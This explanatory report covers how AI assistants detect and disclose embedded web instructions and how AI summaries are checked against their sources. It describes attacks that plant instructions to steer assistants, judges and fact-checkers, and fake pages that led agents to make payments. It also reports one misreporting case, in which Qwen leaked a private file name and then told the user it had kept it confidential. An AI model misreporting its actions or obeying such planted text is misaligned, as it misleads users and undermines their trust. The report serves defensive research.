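| Model | Mentioned a message, unasked | Said it was for another AI, unasked | Said it was for another AI, when asked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29 | 16 | 32 |
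| Qwen 3.5 | 6 | 0 | 31 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 | 0 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 32 |
| All four | 36 of 128 | 16 of 128 | 127 of 128 |

The models mentioned the message in 28% of sessions without the extra sentence and in almost all sessions with it. Most of the reports without the sentence came from one model. The 28% figure is close to the result in Khodayari and colleagues' summary test, where commercial models pointed out the embedded instruction in about a quarter of runs.

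A model that doesn't mention an embedded message may still have understood it. Guey and colleagues confirmed eleven cases in which a model understood a plain-text message under ordinary conditions but didn't tell the user about it. In one, Gemini wrote in its private notes that it would not comply with a request to publish a file name. Its answer gave the correct review status but didn't mention the request.

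That answer did what the user had asked, and a user might not want to hear about every stray message. An attempt to falsify a record is different, because it affects how much the user should trust the page. In the study's worst case, Qwen posted the private file name publicly and then told the user that it had kept the name confidential. Harmful outcomes were rare, occurring in six of the 512 main sessions with harmful messages, all without the extra sentence.

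The request to report worked less well when the message was in a simple letter-substitution code. Reports of harmful messages rose from none to only 70 in 128 sessions, partly because a content filter stopped most of Claude's runs. Some reports may also be false, since the scoring rules registered a report in 7 of the 128 sessions that had the extra sentence but no message. The study used only four types of task, and models had a reason to read the message closely because it contained a reference code the user wanted. They might pay less attention to a message on an ordinary page.

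Training can affect reporting too. In Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's test with malicious emails, the model trained to resist embedded instructions raised no alert for about 1,950 emails, compared with about 440 for the base model without that training. Neither model obeyed the emails, so the two would have looked equally safe in a test of attack success alone. The figures cover only malicious emails, so they don't measure how often either model would raise a false alarm.

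Even a detector's warning may not reach the user. In Claude Code, a probe checks web pages, files and tool outputs for embedded instructions. When it finds a likely one, Anthropic's software adds a warning to the text the model receives. The model can then be more careful, but the user learns of the attempt only if the model mentions it.

### Warnings that helped, and what they cost

The interrupting alert in HAT-Lab helped most where people could check the answer quickly. For cover letters, where the attack produced an odd spelling, 6.3% of participants noticed something with the one-time notice and 40% with the alert. For web searches with invented citations, the shares were 9.8% and 50%. The alert helped much less with travel prices (7.9% and 15%) and email (9.3% and 15%), where participants had to compare several details.

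In a real product, such an alert can appear only when a detector flags something, so it will have the same misses and false alarms as the detector. Warnings can also reassure people. Participants who missed the attack often trusted AI systems more after seeing reminders or alerts, and some said the warnings made them feel safer. Li and colleagues take the high ratings in the alert group as a sign that users accept interruptions. But people in that group who had missed the attack gave the highest ratings for pleasantness, 4.59 out of 5, compared with 3.96 from those who had noticed it.

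Whether a user notices a problem with an approval request can depend on what the screen shows. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who wants to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. An embedded instruction leads the agent to copy the full invoices into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks normal, so nothing in the request is suspicious.

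The researchers compared four versions of the approval screen. Eighty volunteers made 12 decisions each, half of them about harmful actions.

| What the screen showed | Harmful actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
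| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last screen showed that the file came from the full invoices and would go to the auditor, and the user decided whether that was allowed. It worked better than the full log, but the difference could be chance. The improvement over the short description was much larger. At these speeds, though, 50 decisions would take about 28 minutes instead of 14. The participants assessed correct statements about consequences, but in a separate test the team's own monitoring software detected 89.2% of violations. A user who relies on the statement could be misled when the software misses a violation.

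Fewer approval requests don't necessarily lead to better decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people without a software background as they supervised a simulated agent that sometimes exceeded its task. Some decided whether to approve each action. Others first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

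The rules cut the average number of requests from 18.0 to 10.9, but they blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the unwanted activity. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the agent was working. Users had personally approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead under the rules. It was also uncertain whether the rules saved time once Yan included the time spent setting them. Yan scripted the agent's behaviour and used no embedded instructions, so the result concerns supervision in general.

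Another option is to ask users about larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of the plan rejections must reflect disagreement about how to do the work rather than worries about safety, but they show that people read plans. This check would miss an embedded instruction that the agent encounters after the user has approved the plan.

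When an assistant summarises the accounting page, the user has no command or plan to approve, so any warning has to come with the summary. The HAT-Lab results suggest that users should be able to check the warning in seconds. A note that quotes the line of white text and says it was invisible on the page would meet that standard. A general reminder that AI can make mistakes would not, because it gives the user nothing to check.

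## How is a summary checked against its sources?

A user who gets no warning can still compare a summary with the pages it cites. In a *faithful summary*, the sources support every claim, whether or not the sources themselves are right. A person or a program can check for this in five steps:

1. *Split the summary into single claims.* "B costs $12 a month and has a mobile app" contains two claims, and a page may support only one of them.
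2. *Find the passage that each claim rests on.* On a long page, the quickest way is usually to search for a number or a name.
3. *Run an entailment check.* This tests whether the passage, if true, makes the claim true.
4. *Check the citation.* The supporting passage may be on a different page from the one that the summary cites.
5. *Look for omissions.* This step starts from the source instead of the summary. The checker lists the points on the page that matter for the user's question and sees which ones are missing.

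People differ over where one claim ends and the next begins. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, treated each sentence as one claim because "claim" has no clear linguistic definition. They also required a source for every statement about the outside world, even "the Pope is Catholic", because it may not be obvious to some readers.

For the entailment check, the annotators asked whether a reader would accept the claim with "according to the cited pages" in front of it. A claim can share words with its source without being supported by it. In an example from the *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a catalogue of errors in AI answers about news, Gemini wrote that US tariffs on Canada and Mexico applied to "fentanyl-related items". The White House page it cited mentions fentanyl, but describes the tariffs as a punishment for failing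 to act against fentanyl trafficking.

### Two measures of citation quality

Liu and colleagues defined two measures that researchers still use:

- *Citation recall* is the share of claims that their citations fully support.
- *Citation precision* is the share of citations that support their claim.

A citation that supports only part of a claim counts towards precision if the citations together fully support the claim and none of them does so alone. Without this rule, a system would lose marks for combining facts from several pages.

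Suppose the assistant answers the question about accounting programs using the comparison page and the websites of programs A and B. Its summary of these three pages makes five claims and has six citations.

| Claim in the summary | Cited page | Relevant content of that page | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. B costs $12 a month | Comparison page | The same price | Full |
| 2. A handles payroll in more countries than B | A's website | A covers 12 countries | Partial |
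| | B's website | B covers 5 countries | Partial |
| 3. The national auditor rated B the safest | Comparison page | The same claim | Full |
| 4. C has no mobile app | B's website | Nothing about C | None |
| 5. All three programs have a free trial | Comparison page | A and B have one | Partial |

The citations fully support claims 1, 2 and 3, so citation recall is 3/5, or 60%. Four of the six citations count towards precision, so citation precision is 4/6, or about 67%. These four are one each for claims 1 and 3 and both for claim 2, because a reader needs both websites to compare the numbers of countries. The citation for claim 5 doesn't count because no other page fills the gap about program C.

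A system can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If it cited every page on the web after each sentence, its recall would be high and its precision close to zero. If the summary above had a citation only for claim 1, its precision would be 100% and its recall 20%. Researchers therefore sometimes combine the two in an *F1 score*, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The summary above, with its actual citations, has an F1 score of 63%.

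The scores also depend on the rules for accepting a citation. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) trains research agents with a judge that accepts a citation if the page supports "some key points" of the statement. Under that rule, the citation for claim 5 would probably count, which would raise the summary's precision to 83%.

Claim 3 counts as a success even though the rating is false, because both measures check whether sources support a claim, not whether the claim is true. Claim 4 counts as a failure, but it may still be faithful to the sources. If the comparison page also lists C as having no mobile app, the three sources support four of the five claims, and the assistant just cited the wrong page for claim 4.

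Neither measure detects omissions. If the comparison page also mentioned that B's price doubles after a year, a summary without that fact would still score 60% and 67%.

### How software runs the check

An *entailment model* takes a passage and a claim and outputs the probability that the passage supports the claim. Developers train such models on pairs that people or other models have labelled. A model trained mostly on pairs of short sentences can misjudge a claim whose evidence is in two places, like the one about payroll.

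*MiniCheck* (2024) describes a small checking model that addresses this problem through its training data. GPT-4 wrote training examples with realistic factual errors that are hard to spot, and from these the model learned to check each fact in a claim and to combine evidence from several sentences. The best version, with 770 million parameters, matched GPT-4's accuracy on a benchmark that merges several earlier collections of human-labelled claims, at a 400th of the cost. GPT-4 is now an old model, so the lasting result is the lower cost.

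A third option is to use a large language model as the judge. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, did this for *deep research* systems, which search the web at length and write long reports with citations. Several agents usually share the work in such a system, and each passes its results to the next. The researchers compared every sampled sentence with the material that the agent had received:

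1. The judge, GPT-5 mini, copies out every passage in that material that supports the sentence, even partly. Software confirms that the passages occur there word for word, so the judge can't invent evidence. If the passages together don't support the sentence, it is a *hallucination*.
2. The judge works out which citations belong to each passage. The software discards passages without a citation and the judge tests the sentence again. If it now fails, the agent relied on uncited material.
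3. The judge looks at the sentence's own citations. If there are none, the sentence is *uncited*. Otherwise, the judge tests it once more, using only passages whose citations the sentence also carries. If it fails, its citations are *insufficient*.

In the accounting summary, claim 5 would fail at the first step, since no page mentions a free trial for C. Claim 4 would pass the first two steps and fail the third. Knowing which step failed helps a developer, because a wrong fact and a wrong citation need different fixes.

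### Agreement with human checkers

To test the software judge, Hirsch and colleagues had people classify 50 sentences into the same categories, plus one for sentences that need no citation. Two people labelled each sentence, and a third settled any disagreement. The judge's label matched the human label for 76% of the sentences. With so few sentences, the true rate could be from about 63% to 86%.

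The researchers also report Cohen's *κ*, which is 0 when two checkers agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.62 between the software and the final human labels, and 0.71 between the first two people. The software therefore agreed with the final labels somewhat less than the first two people agreed with each other. In the 2023 study by Liu and colleagues, where the questions were simpler, pairs of annotators agreed more than 82% of the time.

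Some disagreement comes from claims that are hard to classify. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of fact-checking models on 14 benchmarks, in which ambiguous human labels substantially changed the models' ranking. The paper also warns that language models tend to favour their own output when judging. A company that uses the same model to write and check its summaries may therefore miss errors.

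A judge's mistakes can distort an audit. Suppose the citations support 90 of a report's 100 claims, and the judge is right 85% of the time on both supported and unsupported claims. It flags 8 or 9 of the 10 unsupported claims, but also 13 or 14 of the 90 supported ones. The audit therefore measures citation recall as 78% instead of 90%.

### When a page supports a claim that came from elsewhere

An entailment check compares two texts, so it can't show how the model produced the claim. A model may have learned B's price in training, or found it on another page, and then cited the comparison page because it lists the same price. Some systems are designed to write the answer first and look for supporting pages afterwards. In the research systems that Hirsch and colleagues tested, the agent that writes the final report works largely from other agents' notes and summaries, so it can cite a page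 whose full text it never received.

A researcher could test whether a page affected a claim by removing the page and having the model answer again. If the claim stays the same, the model probably didn't need that page. AgentWatcher's attention scores are another way to estimate a passage's influence.

A reader who only wants to know whether a price is right can ignore this distinction. It matters more when an answer cites several pages for one claim, because they can look like independent reasons for the answer when the model relied on only one of them, or none.

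### Audits of news answers

The largest audit of AI assistants' answers to news questions is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of four assistants, in 14 languages. The questions came from audiences and included why NASA astronauts were stuck in space. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, opinion added by the assistant, and the separation of opinion from fact.

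| Assistant | Significant problem of any kind | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

Of the answers, 31% had significant problems with sourcing, 20% had significant problems with accuracy, and 14% lacked important context. The 31% includes answers that gave no sources at all, so it is not a rate of false claims. Gemini raises the averages considerably. Without it, about 34% of the answers had a significant problem of any kind, and about 18% had one with sourcing.

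The wording of the questions may have contributed to Gemini's result, because each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. In 54% of its answers, Gemini credited a source, often the broadcaster, without linking to anything that supported the credit. No other assistant did this in more than 4% of its answers. The EBU and BBC suggest that Gemini may have responded to the request only by naming the broadcaster. People who ask a question without naming a source might see this less often.

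The Finnish broadcaster Yle used the term "ceremonial citations" for references that make an answer look well researched but don't support it. When the Belgian broadcaster VRT asked Perplexity about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico, it listed nine pages but used only three. The others included articles on first-class train seats and a mumps outbreak in 2012.

The reviewers worked for news organisations that want more control over how AI companies use their material, so they had an interest in the result. But the BBC's reviewers also recorded an improvement. Of the answers they reviewed, 37% had a significant problem, down from 51% in an earlier round that the BBC published in February 2025.

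In January 2026, the research organisation Polskie Badania Czytelnictwa presented a repeat of the study in Poland. *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości* (Markowska, 2026) reports that the results were similar to those elsewhere. The EBU had said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still gave the October 2025 figures, which describe assistants that are now more than a year old.

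### Audits of medical answers

For the SourceCheckup project, described in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked seven models 800 common medical questions. Their software checked 58,000 pairs of statements and sources, and doctors independently assessed some of the results. Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of answers contained something that the cited sources didn't fully support. When GPT-4o used web search, about 30% of its statements lacked support, and nearly half of its answers were partly unsupported.

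The failure rate is higher for whole answers than for statements because one unsupported statement fails the whole answer. If 30% of statements failed at random, only about 17% of five-statement answers would pass. More than half of GPT-4o's answers passed, so either many were very short or the unsupported statements were concentrated in certain answers.

A reference can be real and still not support the claim it is cited for. In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) examined all 4,979 citations that OpenEvidence, an AI tool for clinicians, gave in reply to 150 prompts, and confirmed none as fabricated. They didn't test whether the references supported the tool's clinical claims, so their result doesn't contradict the findings of Wu and colleagues.

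### Audits of research agents

Onweller and colleagues tested 14 models as research agents that searched the web and wrote reports with citations. Software extracted each sentence with its citations and downloaded the cited pages. It then checked whether each link worked, whether the page was on the right topic, and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. The table shows seven of the models.

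| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the facts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

The links nearly always lead to real pages on the right subject, but for GPT-5.4, the judge found support for fewer than half of the cited facts.

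When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150, the share of supported facts fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The shares of working links and relevant pages stayed above 92% throughout. The researchers think the models mix up facts when they have to combine many pages.

The judge failed a citation if the page contradicted the claim, didn't mention it or left it uncertain, so many of the claims marked unsupported may still be true. The software also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. If the citation was for the last sentence only, the others would fail unfairly. The size of the test is also uncertain. The paper mentions 130 questions, but the models produced usable reports at rates such as 83.3% and 96.7%, which can't come from 130 questions each and would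 fit 30.

Other tests give higher scores. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that citation accuracy on one benchmark ranged from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. On another, which uses real requests from Perplexity's users, the best system reached 65% for citation quality. The share of good citations can vary widely with how it is measured. Because these tests differ in their questions, scoring rules and models, their scores can't be used to tell which company's system is best.

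Hirsch and colleagues tested three open-source systems on 20 research questions to find the stage at which errors arise. They sampled about 200 sentences for most types of agent. Agents that summarised one page at a time made the fewest mistakes. In MS-Agent, 0.9% of the sentences in these summaries had a problem. In Nvidia's AI-Q, an agent that summarised all the results of a search together had problems in 62.0% of its sentences. The two systems use different models, so the number of pages may not explain the whole difference.

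In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in the final reports came from the *orchestrator*, the agent that assembles the report. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were hallucinations, and the rest were missing or incomplete citations. The researchers then told the orchestrator not to use uncited information and gave it extracts from the original pages instead of another agent's notes. These changes raised citation recall by about 5 percentage points without making the reports worse.

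Companies have since released newer models, which may do better. In 2023, Liu and colleagues found that citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences from four AI search products, and that 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to. Those products answered from a few search results, while a research agent may combine hundreds of pages, so comparing the 2023 and 2026 figures doesn't show whether models have improved at the same task.

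### How often readers open the links

Readers seldom open the pages behind an AI summary. Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025 (*Google users are less likely to click on links*, 2025). When a Google results page had an AI summary, people clicked a link in the summary on 1% of visits and an ordinary search result on 8%. When there was no summary, they clicked an ordinary result on 15% of visits. Pew could track only the first three links in each summary, so the real figure for summary links may be slightly above 1%.

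More people say they click source links. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025*, a third of people in six countries said they consistently followed the source links in AI search answers, and 28% said they rarely or never did. The institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that 4% of all respondents in 27 markets always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source. That figure is low mainly because only 9% use chatbots for news. Among those who do, the share is 42%, according to Press Gazette.

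Only one in four UK ChatGPT users said they clicked through to links, according to Reeves (2026), *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms*. The polling company Ipsos ran the survey for a publishers' trade body, which has an interest in showing that AI takes readers away from its members.

Pew's 1% and the 42% measure different things. Pew counted visits to a search page, most of which involve no important question, while the surveys asked people about their habits. People may also overstate how often they check. But chatbot users who click through are more likely than search or social media users to say they want to verify the news, so some do use citations as a check.

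Reeves (2026), in *AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands they cite*, reports a survey that links trust in AI answers to the news brands they name. If readers judge an answer by a familiar name and don't open the link, a citation that doesn't support the claim will reassure them as much as one that does. Several broadcasters in the EBU and BBC study raised a similar concern about long lists of sources. In separate BBC research, 42% of UK adults said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary of it contained errors.

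Annotators in the 2023 study by Liu and colleagues took about four minutes to check each answer and its citations by hand, including the time to rate how fluent and useful the answer was. They had passed a qualifying test and did the same task repeatedly, so most people would probably be slower. Even at that speed, someone who reads ten AI answers a day would spend 40 minutes checking them, and a long research report would take far longer.

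### A check for a reader with little time

A reader can save most of this time by checking only what matters for a decision:

1. *Choose the claims that would change the decision.* These are often a price, a date, a dose, a legal rule or a safety rating. There are seldom more than two or three.
2. *Open the original page.* A second AI summary may repeat the same error, and a working link on the right topic proves little.
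3. *Search the page for the exact number or name.* On most computers, Ctrl+F or Command+F opens the search box. If nothing turns up, try another form, such as "1200" for "1,200" or "twelve" for "12".
4. *Read the sentences around the match.* Check what the number counts, who made the claim and when.

The last step catches errors that a search alone would miss. The EBU and BBC's toolkit describes an answer in which ChatGPT gave the number of bird flu cases in the UK and Europe as seven, which was the number for the UK alone. In another example, Copilot correctly cited a 2023 article for the number of NATO members, but Sweden had joined since then. The claim matched its source, so the article's date was the only sign that the number might be outdated.

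For the accounting summary, a user about to buy program B might check only its price and its safety rating. Searching the comparison page for "$12" leads to the price, and the user would see in the next lines that it doubles after a year. Searching for "auditor" leads to the sentence that attributes the rating to the auditor, so the user should look for B's name in the auditor's own publications.

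## What does a check against the source miss when the source is manipulative?

A check against the source misses anything false or slanted in the source itself, so the accounting page's false claim about the auditor passes every entailment check.

A summary can be faithful to its source without being true. *SECA* (2025), a study of prompts that provoke false answers, defines a factuality error as an answer that is false or can't be verified against outside facts, and a faithfulness error as one that contradicts or misrepresents the text the model received. The claim about the auditor fails only on factuality. If the model added the date program A first went on sale, correctly recalled from its training, that sentence would be true but unfaithful, because none of the pages mentions the date.

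Faithfulness measures also usually ignore the quality of the support. *GSAR* (2026) criticises earlier methods for weighting every supported statement equally, whether the support is a tool-verified value or only general knowledge. A summary therefore scores as much for repeating the invented safety rating as for repeating B's real price.

A manipulative source can defeat the check in five ways.

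### A planted claim

In *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced paid articles into the answers of AI assistants. They studied *generative engine optimization*, the business of getting clients mentioned in AI answers. A vendor writes promotional articles and publishes them through accounts it controls on sites where assistants look for information.

The articles for one client, a bicycle brand, described a traditional hierarchy of "one king and four queens" among road-bike makers, with the client as king. When the researchers asked Baidu's assistant Wenxin to rank road-bike brands, it repeated the hierarchy in two of three runs. An entailment check would pass those sentences because the pages Wenxin cited contained the hierarchy. Google's AI Overviews, however, named an established rival as king and attributed the client's title to commercial promotion.

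The researchers could not determine which page the claim came from, but the case shows why a correct citation is weak evidence when the cited page may be an advertisement.

### A slanted selection

Suppose the accounting page lists three strengths and three drawbacks for each program. A summary could give only B's strengths and only the drawbacks of A and C. The page supports all nine claims, so citation recall and precision are both 100%. A summary that gave only B's drawbacks and only the strengths of A and C would get the same scores and steer the user away from B.

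The check also misses the order in which a summary lists the programs. An entailment check tests one claim at a time, so "B costs $12 a month" has the same support at the top of the summary as at the bottom. An assistant can therefore obey the white line without writing an unsupported sentence. Even "B comes first" could pass if it described a list on the page with B at the top.

Khodayari and colleagues found 502 embedded instructions, on 85 hosts, to give a positive review. An assistant could follow many of them using only true statements. A reader can test for slant by asking the same questions about each program, such as what it costs and what its main drawback is.

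### An omission

If an embedded instruction leads the assistant to leave out the fact that B's price doubles after a year, the answer contains no sentence about the increase to check against the source. Some checking software is explicitly instructed to allow such omissions. For example, a prompt in *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) tells a model to pass an incomplete answer as long as the source supports what the answer does say. That rule suits the prompt's purpose, which is to find invented facts.

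*Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) notes that a model that refuses every question scores 100% for faithfulness. In its tests, ChatGPT-5-mini scored highly on faithfulness in the same conditions where it failed to find the requested facts. The paper recommends always reading the faithfulness score together with the share of facts the model found.

For a summary, the equivalent measure is *coverage*:

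coverage = important points in the summary / important points in the source

If the accounting page makes ten points that matter to a buyer and the summary correctly reports four, its faithfulness is 100% and its coverage is 40%. But someone has to choose the ten points, and the page's author can influence that choice by emphasising some points over others. Measuring coverage also can't reveal facts the author left out.

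### A citation on demand

In their web count, Khodayari and colleagues found 346 attempts, on ten hosts, to get links to a website into an AI system's output, in addition to the 542 demands for a citation.

An assistant that obeys such a demand may still produce an accurate citation. If it cites the accounting page for B's price, the page does give that price, so citation precision doesn't fall. The harm is that the user takes the page for an authority. If the assistant also distrusts all other sources, as most of these demands require, it may leave out a page that contradicts this one.

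*When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (2026) proposes judging a source's reliability separately from deciding whether to cite it. The model first sorts the search results into those it can use as evidence, those it can use only as a fallback and those it must exclude. It then writes the answer and doesn't have to cite every result it kept. This should make an embedded demand for a citation less effective, but the same model makes both decisions after reading the same text, so a manipulative page could influence both.

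### A checker that reads the same text

Software that checks a summary has to read the source, so an instruction embedded in the source can target the checker as well as the assistant. Most experiments on this have tested models that grade answers, known as judges, rather than models that compare summaries with web pages.

In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) had judges choose the better of two answers, then inserted a note addressed to the evaluator into the wrong answer. All the judges had instructions to ignore claims about grading. The test included 14 *decision models*, which return probabilities for fixed questions without writing text and so cost little to run. The table shows how often the note turned a correct verdict into an incorrect one.

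| Judge | Correct verdicts reversed |
|---|---:|
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.6, without reasoning | 2.3% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.3% |
| Five of the decision models | 0.0–4.7% |
| The other nine decision models | 16.7–49.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, a small general-purpose model | 77.3% |

The note often backfired against the stronger judges. Haiku's accuracy rose from 74.6% to 88.1%, apparently because it treated the note as evidence against the answer. Small models did worst overall, which matters because a company that checks millions of summaries has a reason to choose one. But five of the inexpensive decision models held up well, so a company can test for this weakness before choosing.

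Stronger judges were more vulnerable to false signs of authority. Fake citations changed about 30% of the verdicts from every general-purpose judge in the comparison, including Opus 5.5 with reasoning.

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes attacks that give the judge a command from attacks that shift its verdict through content alone. Filters can recognise commands by their wording. For content-only attacks, the study recommends comparing the verdicts of several models, which helps only if the models don't share a weakness. The most effective attack in the study, an adaptive one, succeeded in up to 73.8% of cases.

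Automated fact-checkers search for evidence themselves, so they face the problem more directly. In *Fact2Fiction*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) tested two systems, DEFAME and InFact, that divide a claim into smaller questions and look for evidence on each. Each claim had its own collection of evidence, averaging about 820 items. The researchers planted about eight short texts per claim, equal to 1% of the collection, and counted how often a correct verdict flipped from "supported" to "refuted" or the reverse.

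| What the researchers planted | DEFAME | InFact |
|---|---:|---:|
| A bare assertion of the wrong conclusion | 17.8% | 14.6% |
| An instruction to give the wrong verdict | 19.3% | 16.1% |
| False evidence tailored to the claim | 42.4% | 46.0% |

The instruction flipped barely more verdicts than the bare assertion, and false evidence flipped more than twice as many as either. When planted items equaled 8% of the collection, false evidence flipped about 60% of the verdicts. The survey *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) also reports that accuracy drops as planted evidence increases.

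Both systems ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. He and colleagues also put the false items directly into the collection. *DECEIVE-AFC* (2026) objects that such attacks assume control over sources that is hard to get when a system searches the open web. But that control is easier to get on sites where anyone can post. Such sites supply around 30% of the citations in AI answers to political questions, according to earlier research described in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026).

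### Looking for evidence elsewhere

Because the page can't be used to verify itself, the obvious remedy is to check it against evidence that its author doesn't control. A 2026 test by Zscaler supports this, though Zscaler sells products that detect such pages, so it has an interest in the threat looking serious.

Zscaler had found a fake copy of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Hidden text on the fake site instructed AI models to treat the site as the authoritative DeBank and rank it first. Zscaler asked an agent to identify the trusted DeBank sites and ran the agent on 26 models.

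| What the agent could read | Models that rated the fake site genuine |
|---|---|
| The fake site alone | 1 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| The fake site and other sources, but not the real site | 1 (GPT-5.4) |
| The fake site and the real site | None |

Only GPT-5.4 made the mistake without the real site for comparison, and no model made it with the real site. That difference could easily be chance, so the test is only weak evidence of how much a trusted reference helps. GPT-5.4's error is still instructive because the model had other sources to read, but not the one that would have settled the question.

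Zscaler's staff also knew which site was real and supplied it. A user would have to find the real site, and the attackers had filled the fake one with keywords so that it would appear in searches for DeBank. A bookmark or an address from a bank statement is therefore a better starting point than a new search.

In a companion test, Zscaler showed the same 26 models a page for a fake Python library that presented a small payment as a routine step to get a developer key. Four models paid: two versions of Llama 3, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zscaler ran the test in a closed environment with no real money and set no spending limit, to see how far an agent would go. Amit Banker, a director at the company, told SC Media that the low price may be deliberate, to avoid fraud alerts and stay within an agent's usual limits.

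A check against the page would not have stopped the payment, since the page really did state that the library required a key.

It is unclear whether any real agent paid. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, reports financial losses in an AI-generated summary. Zscaler found only that the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received larger sums than the page requested, possibly from earlier attacks.

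Public records can also counteract planted articles. Tang and colleagues asked assistants whether a stock-advice company was reliable. The company was a client of the promotional network and had a regulatory penalty on record. Of the 25 answers, 19 mentioned the penalty.

If the auditor publishes a full list of its ratings and program B isn't on it, the claim is almost certainly false. B's absence is much weaker evidence if the auditor publishes only some of its work.

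### Rerunning the summary without the passage

A second remedy is to apply the rerun test from the previous section to a single suspicious passage. The user or the assistant's software saves the pages, removes the passage and repeats the request. If nothing else has changed, any difference between the summaries must come from the passage or from chance.

*Beyond the Verdict* (2026) uses this logic to test detectors that examine screenshots of web pages. It replaces suspicious text with harmless text in the same position and style, then runs the detector again. Replacing the text is better than deleting it because deletion also changes the page's length and layout.

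Chance matters because a model can give different answers to identical requests. Tang and colleagues put each question to each assistant three times, and in 29% of cases only some of the three answers named the client. Some of that variation may come from the assistants finding different pages, so the pages should be saved first.

One run of each version is therefore not enough. Suppose B comes first in nine of ten summaries with the white line and in three of ten without it. If the line had no effect, a gap at least that large would arise only about 2% of the time, so the line very probably had an effect. Deleting B's price would change the summary too, so an effect doesn't show that the line is malicious. The reviewer still has to read the passage and decide what it is for.

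If the summaries do *not* differ, there are several possible explanations:

- The model ignored the passage.
- The passage takes effect only under conditions that the test didn't meet, such as a particular follow-up question.
- Another passage that nobody has found has the same effect.
- The rest of the page is persuasive enough without it.

An experiment on repeated news reports illustrates the last two. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash news reports containing false claims about invented people. The model accepted all of the claims when three outlets carried the same report, and 93% when only one did. Removing two of the three reports would have barely changed how often the model accepted the claims, even though the reports were its only basis for believing them.

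A rerun also can't show that the auditor's rating was false. Removing the sentence that gives the rating could show only that it influenced the summary.

### Comparing several sources

Checking a claim against several pages works if their writers gathered their information separately. Suppose each of three writers has a 10% chance of making the same mistake. If they work independently, the chance that all three make it is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If two of them copy the third, the chance is still 10%.

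Copying is common even without intent to deceive. Metales and colleagues found that at least 18.9% of a sample of 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 had a near-copy at another outlet. Most copies came from news agencies, shared ownership or licensed content.

The team then tested whether models treat copies as confirmation. The table shows what share of 80 false claims about invented people each model accepted.

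| Model | One report | Three identical reports | Three identical reports and a note that they share one source |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

The two small models, Llama and phi4, were far more likely to accept a claim after seeing copies, and the note did not significantly change this. Gemini 2.5 Pro overcorrected in response to the note and also rejected true claims, which it should have treated like claims with a single source. None of these models is current, and newer ones may do better.

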